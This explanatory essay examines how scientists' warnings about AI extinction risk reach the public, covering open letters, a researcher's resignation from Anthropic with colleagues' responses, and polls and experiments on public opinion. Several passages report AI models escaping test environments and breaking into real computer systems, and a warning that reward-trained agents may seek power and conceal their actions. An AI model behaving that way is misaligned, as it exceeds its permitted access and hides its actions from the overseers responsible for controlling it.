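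The steps may also depend on each other. In the example, both steps might be likely if alignment is hard and unlikely if it is easy. Only the first and last combinations would then be possible, and the mean would rise from 25% to 41%. An author who treats the steps as unrelated can therefore get a reassuringly low total just by multiplying their probabilities.

### What an expert median is evidence of

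A median estimate shows what a group of experts believe. It is also some evidence about the risk itself, and the strength of that evidence depends on what the experts would have said if the danger were negligible.

Suppose a reader thinks the danger is equally likely to be serious or negligible. If it is serious, she thinks there is an 80% chance that experts would give a median estimate of at least 3%. If it is negligible, she puts that chance at 40%, because worried people are more likely to join the field and survey answers are imprecise. When she learns that the median is 3%, she should think the danger is twice as likely to be serious as negligible. But if she believes experts would have said 3% either way, their answer should not change her mind.

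Experts in the tournament were much more accurate than educated members of the public, so their forecasts do reflect evidence, at least on questions about the next few years. When they were wrong about AI, they had usually underestimated its progress. This makes it harder to dismiss them as exaggerating what AI can do, though they could still be overestimating the harm it will cause.

The figure is still too imprecise to distinguish a 3% risk from a 1% or 10% risk. A quarter of the tournament's AI experts put the risk at 0.25% or less.

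## How have scientists taken their warnings to the public?

Few people outside the field read forecasting studies. Most hear about the danger through open letters, interviews and resignation posts, many of which give no probability. People who sign an open letter publicly endorse someone else's wording, rather than privately choosing a number as they would in a survey. Between 2023 and 2026, AI researchers signed four well-known open letters, each of which committed them to something different.

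### The open letters

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extreme risks from technology, published the letter in March, days after GPT-4 came out. It referred to "profound risks to society and humanity" but gave no probability. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories by the end of the month, including Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the heads of the AI companies Stability AI and Conjecture.

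The open letter specified who should pause, what they should pause and for how long, but the Future of Life Institute still had to explain the demand. Its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) says that a pause would not end all AI research or affect systems already on the market. It adds that these answers do not necessarily reflect the views of the signatories, who had agreed only to the letter.

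Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence of 22 words. The signatories agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed, and so did the company leaders Altman, Hassabis and Amodei. According to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), no leaders from Meta had signed.

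The sentence does not specify a probability, a cause, a remedy or who should act. Making extinction risk "a global priority" could mean paying for more research or closing every AI company. The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war is about importance, not likelihood, so someone who puts the risk at 1% and someone who puts it at 90% could both sign.

The organisers mainly wanted to make the subject easier to talk about, as they explained in a preamble more than twice as long as the statement itself (DW, *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'*, 2023). A researcher who worries about extinction may keep quiet because she expects her colleagues to laugh, but a public list of names shows her that many of them worry too. The announcement *Statement on AI Extinction* describes the aim as bringing the risk "further into the overton window", the range of opinions people can express without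 seeming extreme.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute went much further with its *Statement on Superintelligence*, whose signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it will be safe and controllable, as well as "strong public buy-in". *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists Hinton and Bengio alongside five Nobel laureates, the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, evangelical leaders and Prince Harry. The list includes no head of a leading AI company. The statement soon had more than 50,000 signatures, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*.

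An introduction above that statement lists several worries, starting with people becoming economically obsolete and ending with "even potential human extinction". A pastor could therefore sign out of concern for human dignity while thinking extinction very unlikely. The statement also doesn't specify who would enforce the prohibition or how anyone would establish that scientists had reached a consensus.

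Employees of AI companies published the fourth text, *Pacing the Frontier*, on 28 July 2026, shortly after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of automated AI development. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) explains that they were asking for the ability to slow down later, not for any company to slow down now, because a company that does so alone may lose to a less cautious rival.

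The letter had 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous, according to a copy of the list made on the first day (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). By 2 August it had 1,324 (Willison, 2026). Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed the letter, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it.

| Text | Demand | Who should act | What a signatory could still believe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | AI labs | The main danger is something milder than extinction |
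| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Make reducing the risk of extinction a global priority | Not specified | AI development should continue at full speed |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it | Not specified | Extinction is unlikely |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Develop tools for controlling the pace of AI development | US government, with other countries | Nobody should slow down yet |

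### Why short texts get more signatures

A letter loses potential signatories with each claim that some of them reject. Suppose 1,000 worried researchers would sign a bare statement that AI could cause extinction. If 60% of them think the risk is above 10%, half of those expect the cause to be loss of control, and half of that group support a pause, only 150 would sign a text containing all three claims. The news site techyes reports that the organisers of the 22-word statement trimmed it to make it as broadly acceptable as possible.

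The July letter is longer, but its organisers also avoided claims that would have put off signatories. The blogger thezvi, who supports the letter, writes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that it helped that the organisers asked for preparation instead of action, wrote "pace" instead of "pause", and did not spell out how bad the outcome could be.

As a result, people with very different views could sign. Micah Carroll of OpenAI commented that the world might urgently want a coordinated slowdown "or an indefinite ban on AI development". Another OpenAI employee, who goes by viemccoy, signed the same text but wrote, "I'm not in favor of stopping".

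Nate Soares, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and thinks catastrophe is very likely, thought the statement compromised too much. He objected to the opening sentence, in which the signatories wrote that AI could make the future much better but that this "is not guaranteed". He argued that nobody would describe a bridge as a promising way to improve commuting if engineers disagreed about whether its chance of collapsing was 2–20% or 90%. He also thought the phrase "emerging risks" was ambiguous, since the public would think of today's hacking incidents and many signatories would think of machines replacing humanity. Thezvi agreed that the wording was deliberately ambiguous but thought that was the right decision.

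The disagreement is partly about the purpose of a letter. A vague letter signed by famous people can persuade a politician that the subject is respectable, but it is poor evidence of what the signatories believe, and they may interpret it differently afterwards. For example, Russell described the 2025 statement as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. In the same announcement, Max Tegmark, president of the institute that organised the statement, said that experts wanted to ban superintelligence.

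The number of signatures is hard to interpret too. By one count quoted by thezvi, the July letter's signatories made up 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. These percentages are low partly because the totals, taken from LinkedIn, include all staff, even lawyers and receptionists. Those who did not sign may have disagreed, never seen the letter, or preferred not to discuss their employer in public. So the letter shows that more than a thousand insiders, some of them very senior, wanted a way to slow down, but not that most insiders did.

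### The objection about present harms

Some critics object that statements about extinction draw attention away from harm that AI already does, such as helping people spread false information. This objection applies most clearly to the 22-word statement that the scientists and company leaders signed, because extinction is the only outcome it covers. In the press release, which they did not sign, the Center for AI Safety called it "crucial" to address the harms people already suffer, and its director, Dan Hendrycks, said governments should deal with immediate and future risks together.

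The objection assumes that concern about extinction competes with concern about present harms. The two do compete for newspaper space and ministers' time, but some remedies serve both. A government that can inspect AI models before release, for example, could look for both bias and dangerous abilities. Experiments could test whether reading about extinction makes people care less about present harms. The 2025 statement is less open to the objection because its introduction lists jobs and civil liberties before extinction.

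### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, 27, resigned from Anthropic and explained why in seven posts on X. He had spent three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, researching pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from huge amounts of text. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that Coxon thought OpenAI's staff had not fully absorbed what was at stake. He wrote that Anthropic's staff had, but that they were "locked in a race to get there first" because they did not trust anyone else to build the technology safely.

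The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* stresses that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate for the pressure the researchers were under, not fake. In Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but he predicted that a company under pressure to race would have to "cut corners".

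Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance of all humans dying within a decade at more than 10%. He also wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. According to Common Dreams, he added that "the risk from present models is low". The radio station Gaydio reported that he was worried instead about superintelligence, which he thought could arise when AI builds a smarter version of itself, and that he said this was happening faster than expected. GDN Online noted that he did not explain how superintelligence would kill everyone.

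The caveat is consistent with Anthropic's official position. The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message* reports that in August the company judged the risk of catastrophe from its current models to be low, partly because they probably lacked the necessary abilities. Someone who read only the 10% figure might have thought that Hubinger was afraid of existing chatbots.

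Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, posted a longer explanation in a personal capacity. He wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction or something similarly bad, possibly within a few years, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He said they continue because of commercial incentives and because they believe less responsible developers would otherwise build the technology first. According to Marks, current alignment methods can "nudge" AI towards better behaviour but cannot align it robustly, and the plan, as far as one existed, was to make AI good enough at alignment research to align its own successors. He also linked the episode to the July letter, which he had signed because he wanted time to work out how to build AI more safely.

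Other researchers supported Coxon, though not always for the same reason. Joe Benton of Anthropic called his account "broadly accurate", and Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, said many researchers believe they are building something that could kill everyone. Common Dreams also quotes Jonathan Richard Schwarz, another former DeepMind scientist, whose stated worry was that AI companies were gaining too much power. Hinton and Bengio also spoke up within days.

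Paul Christiano published the most detailed statement, *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), on 9 September, as he was joining the OpenAI Foundation's board and its safety committee. He argues that AI may soon be able to do all AI research, perhaps within months and perhaps only after several years. If AI then improves itself quickly enough, six months could bring more progress in algorithms than all the years since 2017, when researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models. He also warns that developers train AI agents to get as much reward as they can, which could lead the agents to seek power and hide what they have done. If people build superintelligence without better alignment, he expects them to lose control of it permanently, and "then most people could die".

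Christiano put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. These figures imply that he expects the danger to grow. If humanity gets through the first year, the risk over the following two is about 11.5%, or roughly 6% a year. He described the numbers as a way to communicate how big he thinks the problem is, not as the product of a model.

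Christiano's 15% is not directly comparable with Hubinger's 10%, because Hubinger estimated the chance that all humans die, over a period more than three times as long. Christiano estimated the chance of losing control, after which most people "could" die, so his figure includes futures in which they survive.

Christiano's new job also affected how people read his words. One commenter on his statement found it funny that he had softened his writing just as the subject reached the front pages, while another thought the statement was still stark by his earlier standards. A critic feared that anyone affiliated with OpenAI would stop speaking honestly about it. Staying at a company may let scientists influence it, but they can speak more freely after leaving, as Hinton did when he left Google.

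Amodei responded within the week. "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him", he wrote, according to the technology blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*. He also published a plan under which Anthropic would keep building. Paddo concluded that the two men had always disagreed about what someone who accepts the facts should do, not about the facts themselves.

### What Coxon left out

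Coxon's posts shared some strengths and weaknesses with a short open letter. Forlini (2026) complained in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* that Coxon gave no proof, named no dangerous project and proposed no law. The journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear", which she expected to produce terrible policy. Ian Krietzberg, who covers AI for Puck News, said Coxon was not a whistleblower because he had revealed nothing confidential.

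These complaints are accurate, but documents about one bad decision would not have proved his main point, that competition makes such decisions likely at every company. The lack of detail probably also helped his colleagues support him, since Hubinger could publicly confirm that Anthropic's staff fear extinction but could hardly have confirmed a leaked email. Forlini herself suggested that Coxon had made it easier for others to speak, because they would not feel they had to bring proof.

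The computer scientist Cal Newport thinks talk of extinction hides a smaller, more immediate problem. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he describes an AI agent as an ordinary program that repeatedly prompts a language model for the next step and then carries it out. He argues that most agents are harmless. The ones behind the summer's break-ins were unusual because their developers had given them hacking tools, removed the model's guardrails, placed few limits on their actions and left them running unsupervised for long periods. Newport does not believe such agents can become superintelligent on their own, but he thinks they can do a lot of damage, and he wants companies to stop making them more powerful.

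This is more useful to a regulator than "AI could kill us all", because an inspector could check for each of those four conditions. But Newport assumes that Hubinger was "likely referring to" these agents, whereas Hubinger had said that present models pose little risk and that he feared AI that improves itself. Newport also thinks companies could give up such agents and lose almost nothing. That is doubtful if the companies expect agents that work unsupervised for long periods to automate AI research, as the signatories of the July letter believed might soon happen.

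### Why this warning spread

Coxon's first post had over 100 million views by the next morning and 169 million by 13 September. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares this with two earlier resignations. In May 2024 Jan Leike left OpenAI, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and his post got 6.1 million views. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic, warning that "the world is in peril", and his post got about a million views in two days. Lichtenberg is wrong to write of 100 million accounts, because X can count the same user more than once. People who saw the post also did not necessarily agree with it.

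One explanation is that insiders confirmed the claim. Readers could dismiss Coxon as a disgruntled former employee, but not Hubinger, the head of alignment science at the same company. News coverage supports this, since Gaydio and GDN Online both opened with Hubinger's estimate rather than the resignation. Hubinger had also given a number, which Coxon had not.

The content of a warning can affect how the press reports it, and Sharma's would have been hard for most journalists to turn into a headline about extinction. According to Gizmodo, he attributed the peril to "a whole series of interconnected crises", not just AI, and referred readers to a book on "CosmoErotic Humanism".

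Lichtenberg puts more weight on anger about data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI. When Leike resigned, hardly anyone was campaigning against them. Polls first found a majority against new data centres in February and March 2026, around the time of Sharma's post. By September, 77% of respondents in a Reuters/Ipsos survey were worried about higher electricity prices. People who already resented AI companies had a reason to share an accusation against them. This may explain why the post spread, but higher electricity prices are not evidence that AI will kill everyone.

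The summer's break-ins by AI models probably did more to make people believe the warnings, because those about AI escaping control no longer depended entirely on theory. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had announced, about a week apart, that their models had escaped test environments and entered real computer systems.

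A less flattering explanation is the availability cascade, a concept described by the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. People tend to judge how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind. When they hear a claim often, it seems more plausible, so they repeat it and others hear it more often, even if the evidence for it hasn't changed.

A related process, the information cascade, can mislead even careful people. Suppose readers start out thinking a warning is as likely to be true as false, and each one's private judgement of it is right 60% of the time. They share the warning if they think it more likely true than false, and follow their own judgement when the evidence is balanced. Each favourable judgement multiplies the odds that the warning is true by 0.6 / 0.4, or 1.5. If the first two readers share it, the third sees odds of 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25 to 1, in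 its favour. Even if her own judgement goes against it, the odds only fall to 1.5 to 1, so she shares it too. Everyone after her does the same, and a million shares contain no more evidence than the first two. If the warning is false, the first two readers will both misjudge it 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%, of the time.

Cascades can spread true claims as well as false ones, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence for or against the claims. Cascades also do not explain why Coxon's post spread widely and Sharma's did not, unless the reason was luck, such as which accounts shared it first. Nobody can measure how much public anger, the break-ins and the insiders' replies each contributed, because they coincided in September and there are only three resignations to compare.

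Cascades also matter when judging the insiders, because Coxon, Hubinger, Marks and Benton worked at the same company and had probably heard many of the same arguments. They are very well placed to report what their colleagues believe, but their four opinions on whether AI will cause extinction are much weaker evidence than four independent ones. Marks's claim about senior employees would be easy to check with an anonymous survey.

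### The charge of marketing

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public as early as mid-October, at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. Critics accused it of what Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) calls "fear marketing". The accusation is that a product powerful enough to end the world sounds valuable to investors, and that the warnings might bring regulation that large companies can afford but smaller rivals cannot.

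Anthropic's staff must stay for six months before they own any of their shares, and Coxon left after four. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation", he told Axios. He still owned a stake in OpenAI, but he had just accused that company of gambling with people's lives.

That answer does not cover Hubinger and Marks, who stayed and may own shares. A better defence of them is that their posts would make poor advertising, since saying that the company has no plan for controlling its future products could scare off investors or lead a government to ban those products. Anthropic had also been saying since March 2023, more than three years before the share sale, that nobody knew how to make powerful AI reliably safe. Coxon wrote that executives toned down their fears for the press and were more frightened in private, whereas a marketing campaign would exaggerate those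 fears in public. Axios' reporters had heard similar fears from dozens of insiders over several months.

The July signatories faced the same accusation. In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, O'Callahan (2026) replied that he signed simply because he agreed with the letter, and that everyone he knew who had signed was sincere. He suspected that some critics preferred to believe in hidden motives because the alternative was disturbing. That suspicion is no better supported than the critics' guesses about the signatories' motives. His testimony about sincerity is more useful, but it does not fully answer the charge about regulation. An employee can honestly want rules that would also protect the employer from competition, so governments need to examine the rules themselves.

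### What 10% means inside and outside a laboratory

Hubinger's number shocked many people who had never heard such an estimate, though it was no higher than the figures Hinton and Musk had been giving for years. Safety researchers know colleagues who say 50% or 90%, so to them 10% can sound moderate. They may also say 10% to express deep uncertainty, while outsiders think of a 10% chance that a plane will crash.

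The two groups also compare the 10% with different alternatives. Suppose an employee thinks the risk is 10% if her company keeps building AI and 12% if it quits and less careful rivals continue. She can be terrified of AI and still go to work, because she believes the risk would be higher without her company. A member of the public is more likely to compare 10% with the risk if nobody builds superintelligence, which is close to zero. Unlike aircraft passengers, who can refuse to board, people also can't opt out of an experiment that might kill everyone.

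The employee's reasoning depends on her 12%, which is a guess about how her rivals would behave. Coxon told Axios that people in the industry sometimes show "excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China", and that this helps them justify pressing ahead. If the rivals are no more reckless than her own company, or would slow down if her company did, she loses her reason for staying.

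## Do the warnings change what the public believes?

On 13–15 September 2026, a few days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the polling company Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults for Politico. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% saw a "significant" risk and 26% a "moderate" one. Press reports rounded the total, 63%, up to two-thirds.

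A single poll cannot show that the warnings changed anyone's mind. To find out, pollsters have to ask the same question before and after a warning, or researchers have to give the warning to some people and not to others.

### "Possible", "likely" and "concerned"

Changing a poll question can shift the result more than three years of warnings have. In April 2023, soon after the open letter calling for a pause, YouGov polled 1,000 adult US citizens about AI and extinction, and Rethink Priorities polled 2,444 US adults.

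| Answer in April 2023 | Pollster | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Did not call it impossible for AI to end the human race | YouGov | 90% |
| Very or somewhat concerned that AI will do so | YouGov | 46% |
| AI is very or somewhat likely to do so (no deadline) | YouGov | 44% |
| At least moderately likely within 50 years | Rethink Priorities | 22% |
| At least moderately likely within 10 years | Rethink Priorities | 9% |
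| AI is the most likely cause of human extinction | Rethink Priorities | 4% |

These figures are all compatible. Someone who puts the risk at one in a million should not call it impossible, so the 90% includes people who hardly believe in the danger. "Likely" is a stronger claim, but without a deadline it could refer to the next decade or the next million years. With a deadline of 50 years, the share was half as large, although the two pollsters also offered slightly different answer choices.

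"Concerned" is the most ambiguous of the three words. As Rethink Priorities pointed out, it could mean that people think extinction is probable, think it would be terrible, or feel anxious about it. Someone who puts the risk at 1% might be very concerned because everyone could die, while someone who thinks extinction is likely but centuries away might not be concerned. In YouGov's poll, 62% thought an act of God was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but only 42% were concerned about it.

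Some people also say they are concerned about almost anything a pollster mentions. A quarter of YouGov's respondents were at least somewhat concerned that an alien invasion would end the human race, and one in ten were concerned about all nine causes on its list. Only 43% had said they were concerned about human extinction in general, but 66% were concerned when YouGov named nuclear weapons as a cause. The second figure should not be higher, since extinction by nuclear weapons is one form of extinction, but naming a cause seems to make it easier to imagine.

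Rethink Priorities checked for the opposite bias, that people might hide their fears to avoid seeming unhinged. It asked respondents to guess what share of other Americans considered extinction from AI at least moderately likely within ten years. The median guess was 13%, a little above the 9% who said so themselves. Some people may have understated their own fears, or people may just be bad at guessing what others think.

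### Concern since 2023

YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are that AI might wipe out humanity, which lets us measure a trend. It asked 20,810 adults in early April 2023 and repeated the question that November (YouGov 2023). MarketingProfs reports the late 2024 result, and YouGov (2025) reports the next two.

| Date of survey | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|
| Early April 2023 | 46% |
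| 7–11 April 2023 | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 43% |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 43% |

The two April surveys gave the same result, even though YouGov had changed the questions that came before this one and only respondents to the first survey had just read about the fears expressed in the pause letter. This suggests that the earlier questions had not frightened people into saying they were concerned.

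Concern then fell by ten points in about 20 months, although Hinton, Bengio and others kept warning about extinction. It rose by six points between March and June 2025, which only returned it to its level of late 2023. That rise could be partly chance. The June poll had a margin of error of about four points, and if the March poll had the same margin, the difference between them has a margin of nearly six.

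The 2025 rise may also have little to do with extinction. Over roughly the same months, the share of Americans who expected AI to have a negative effect on society rose from 34% to 47%. People who have come to dislike AI because of deepfakes or chatbots may give more worried answers about human extinction.

Other pollsters found different trends in attitudes to AI. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) reports that the share of adults who are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life jumped from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, and was still 52% in June 2026. The jump came when ChatGPT was spreading and scientists were starting to warn about extinction, so its timing fits both explanations. Gallup (2026) found that attitudes improved for two years before becoming less positive in 2026. The change was greatest among young adults, who had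 become more sceptical about how businesses use AI and its effect on jobs.

### Liberals and conservatives move apart

The national figures don't show how differently liberals and conservatives have changed. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern among liberals rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while concern among conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Conservatives were slightly more worried than liberals in 2023 but 17 points less worried in 2026.

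A shift like this is easy to miss in a national average. If liberals make up 30% of adults and nobody else changes their mind, a rise of 19 points among liberals raises the national average by less than six points.

YouGov had published this comparison by 15 September 2026, a week after Coxon's resignation, but the interviews may have taken place before the resignation. Even if they all took place afterwards, a comparison that starts in 2023 cannot show how much of the change happened in that week.

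The parties seem to have begun dividing before then. When YouGov polled Americans in February and March 2026, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned about the risk that "a technology", not specifically AI, would end the human race. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) also reports that attitudes had shifted along party lines by August. Democrats had been more trusting in late 2024, when 56% had confidence in AI to act in the public interest, compared with 45% of Republicans.

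After the resignation, the size of the partisan gap depended on the question. *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (YouGov, 2026) describes a survey of 18–21 September in which 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI "very serious". The gap was smaller in the Politico poll, where 70% of 2024 Kamala Harris voters and 60% of Donald Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the two groups were equally likely to call it "almost certain".

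Many Republicans therefore accept that the danger exists, but they are less likely to treat it as urgent. They also differ from Democrats over what to do. Among Harris voters, 58% wanted to pause AI development and 28% wanted to continue, while Trump voters were almost evenly split, at 44% and 40%.

Trump has dismissed warnings about extinction, and some of his supporters may have come to agree with him. That could explain why conservatives did not become more worried, but not why liberals did. Liberals may have been reacting against Trump's enthusiasm for AI, or they may have had unrelated reasons, such as concern about jobs. Researchers could test how much the messenger matters by showing people the same warning but randomly attributing it to a Republican, a Democrat or a scientist.

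### The polls of September 2026

The highest figure of the month came from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September. It found that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", with 38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. This is 30 points above YouGov's result from June 2025, but the questions differ too much for the gap to show that concern rose. YouGov asked about AI causing the end of the human race, while Quinnipiac asked about a potential threat to survival, which can exist without anyone dying.

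In March, Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) had found that 80% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned about AI in general. The March question covered every possible worry about AI, so the lower September figure of 73% does not show that concern fell.

One question appeared in both polls. In September, 53% thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. The summer's break-ins by AI models and Coxon's resignation happened between the polls, so they do not seem to have made people much more pessimistic about AI in their own lives. They could still have made people more afraid of extinction, since someone can find a chatbot useful and still worry about later models.

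Americans also rank the dangers differently from AI company insiders. Hubinger and Marks warned mainly about AI that its makers cannot control. When Quinnipiac made people choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. Still, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported on 18 September that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

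Quinnipiac found that 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In the Politico poll, though, about half thought that AI leaders who warn of extinction believe what they are saying, and only 26% thought the warnings were marketing. Both findings can hold because people can believe an executive who says a product is dangerous without trusting that executive to make it safe.

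Support for stopping AI development depends heavily on which alternatives a poll offers. Politico's poll, which described AI as already "good enough," found 48% for a pause and 31% for continuing. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47% chose to slow down. CBS News also found that Americans preferred slowing AI to stopping it. Some people who chose a pause in the Politico poll may have preferred a slowdown. That would fit the AP-NORC poll covered by Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026), in which 64% said AI was developing too fast.

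The September polls show what Americans thought after the warnings had spread, but not how many would have given the same answers in August. Politico's poll also doesn't show that the majority was "terrified", as Landymore's headline says, because it asked about the size of the risk, and people can judge a risk to be moderate without feeling much fear. In April 2023, when 46% told YouGov they were concerned about extinction from AI, 72% of Rethink Priorities' respondents said that in daily life they worried about AI's negative effects only a little or not at all.

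### Believing it without making it a priority

The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters taken from 29 May to 3 June 2026. Of those polled, 27% thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues.

Of all voters, 27% thought extinction likely, and a quarter thought so but left AI out of their top two issues. That leaves about 2% who thought extinction likely and ranked AI in their top two, which is fewer than one in ten of those who expected extinction. This also means that about two-thirds of the voters who ranked AI had some other reason, such as jobs.

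"Don't care" is too strong. Respondents could name only two issues, so a voter who ranked AI third, behind prices and healthcare, would count as not caring. But it is still strange to expect the end of humanity and rank two other problems above it. Some voters may expect extinction in the distant future, or think no politician can prevent it. Others may have called extinction "likely" to express dislike of AI, without believing it firmly enough to act on it.

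Lakshya Jain, The Argument's director of political data, thinks the danger will remain theoretical to people until they see its effects in their own lives. He compares it with abortion in the United States. Ending the constitutional right to abortion was already unpopular, but polls did not show how badly it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court ended it. AI may follow the same pattern, though voters could not respond after an extinction. Jain's colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worries that only a crisis would make voters treat AI as a priority.

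Rethink Priorities' 2023 survey gives some support to the idea that people worry most about harms they can picture. Respondents who expected AI to do more harm than good were much more likely to worry about it in daily life. Expecting extinction was less strongly linked to worry. Losing a job is easier to imagine than the end of humanity, and people may feel they can do something about it.

The Argument's poll came before the break-ins and the resignation, so it does not show whether those events made AI a higher priority. A politician who reads that 63% of Americans see at least a moderate risk should still be careful about assuming many of them will vote based on it.

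### What experiments show

The best evidence that warnings can change opinions comes from randomised experiments. These assign people at random to read a warning or not, so the groups should differ on average only in what they have read. A large enough difference in their answers must therefore come from the warning.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, used this method to test the complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. They published the results in the journal *PNAS* in 2025 as *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In three online experiments, 10,800 people in the US and the UK saw news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate problems such as bias, or its benefits. Hoes and Gilardi had registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to search the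 data afterwards for a convenient result.

Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophic risks but did not reduce their concern about immediate ones. In every group, people were much more worried about immediate harms than about extinction. The experiments are good evidence against the idea that fearing extinction more makes readers care less about harms such as bias. But they tested individual readers, so they cannot rule out that the two kinds of risk compete for news coverage or ministers' time.

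In April 2023, YouGov ran a smaller randomised test of whether endorsements matter. It asked one group whether they would support a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. A second group first read that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the pause letter, and why. A third group read the same information and the critics' reply that the letter overstated the risks.

| What respondents read before the question | Support a pause | Oppose it |
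|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the letter | 57% | 22% |
| The technology leaders' warning | 61% | 19% |
| The warning and the critics' reply | 60% | 20% |

YouGov concluded that the wording had little effect. But with about 330 people in each group, the difference between two groups has a margin of error of at least seven points, so the test could not distinguish an increase in support of several points from chance. Many respondents had probably already heard about the letter, so people in the first group may have known of the warning even though the survey didn't show it to them. The experiment described earlier, in which Field gave AI researchers short texts about dangerous technology, was even smaller and found no clear effect.

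None of these tests varied the probability in the warning. We therefore do not know whether "a 10% chance of extinction" persuades more people than "a serious risk", or whether 50% would persuade more people than 10% or just sound unbelievable.

### A talk at Harvard and a debate in Toronto

Live events give people more time with the arguments than a headline does. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares gave a talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Yudkowsky. He spoke for about 13 minutes, then spent 35 minutes talking with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics teacher who raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience before and after the event.

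About 180 people came, and 89 of them completed both surveys. They estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies developed it "largely unimpeded". Their median estimate rose from 50% to 70% and the mean from 50.5% to 56.9%.

The 20-point jump in the median exaggerates the change. People chose from seven ranges, and Kestin and Soares counted everyone in a range at its midpoint. If the person in the middle moved from 59% to 61%, the median would rise from 50% to 70%, the midpoints of the 40–60% and 60–80% ranges. The mean is more informative, and it rose by about six points. Most people, 54 of the 89, did not change their answer, while 29 raised their estimate and six lowered it.

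People who knew less about the subject moved more.

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

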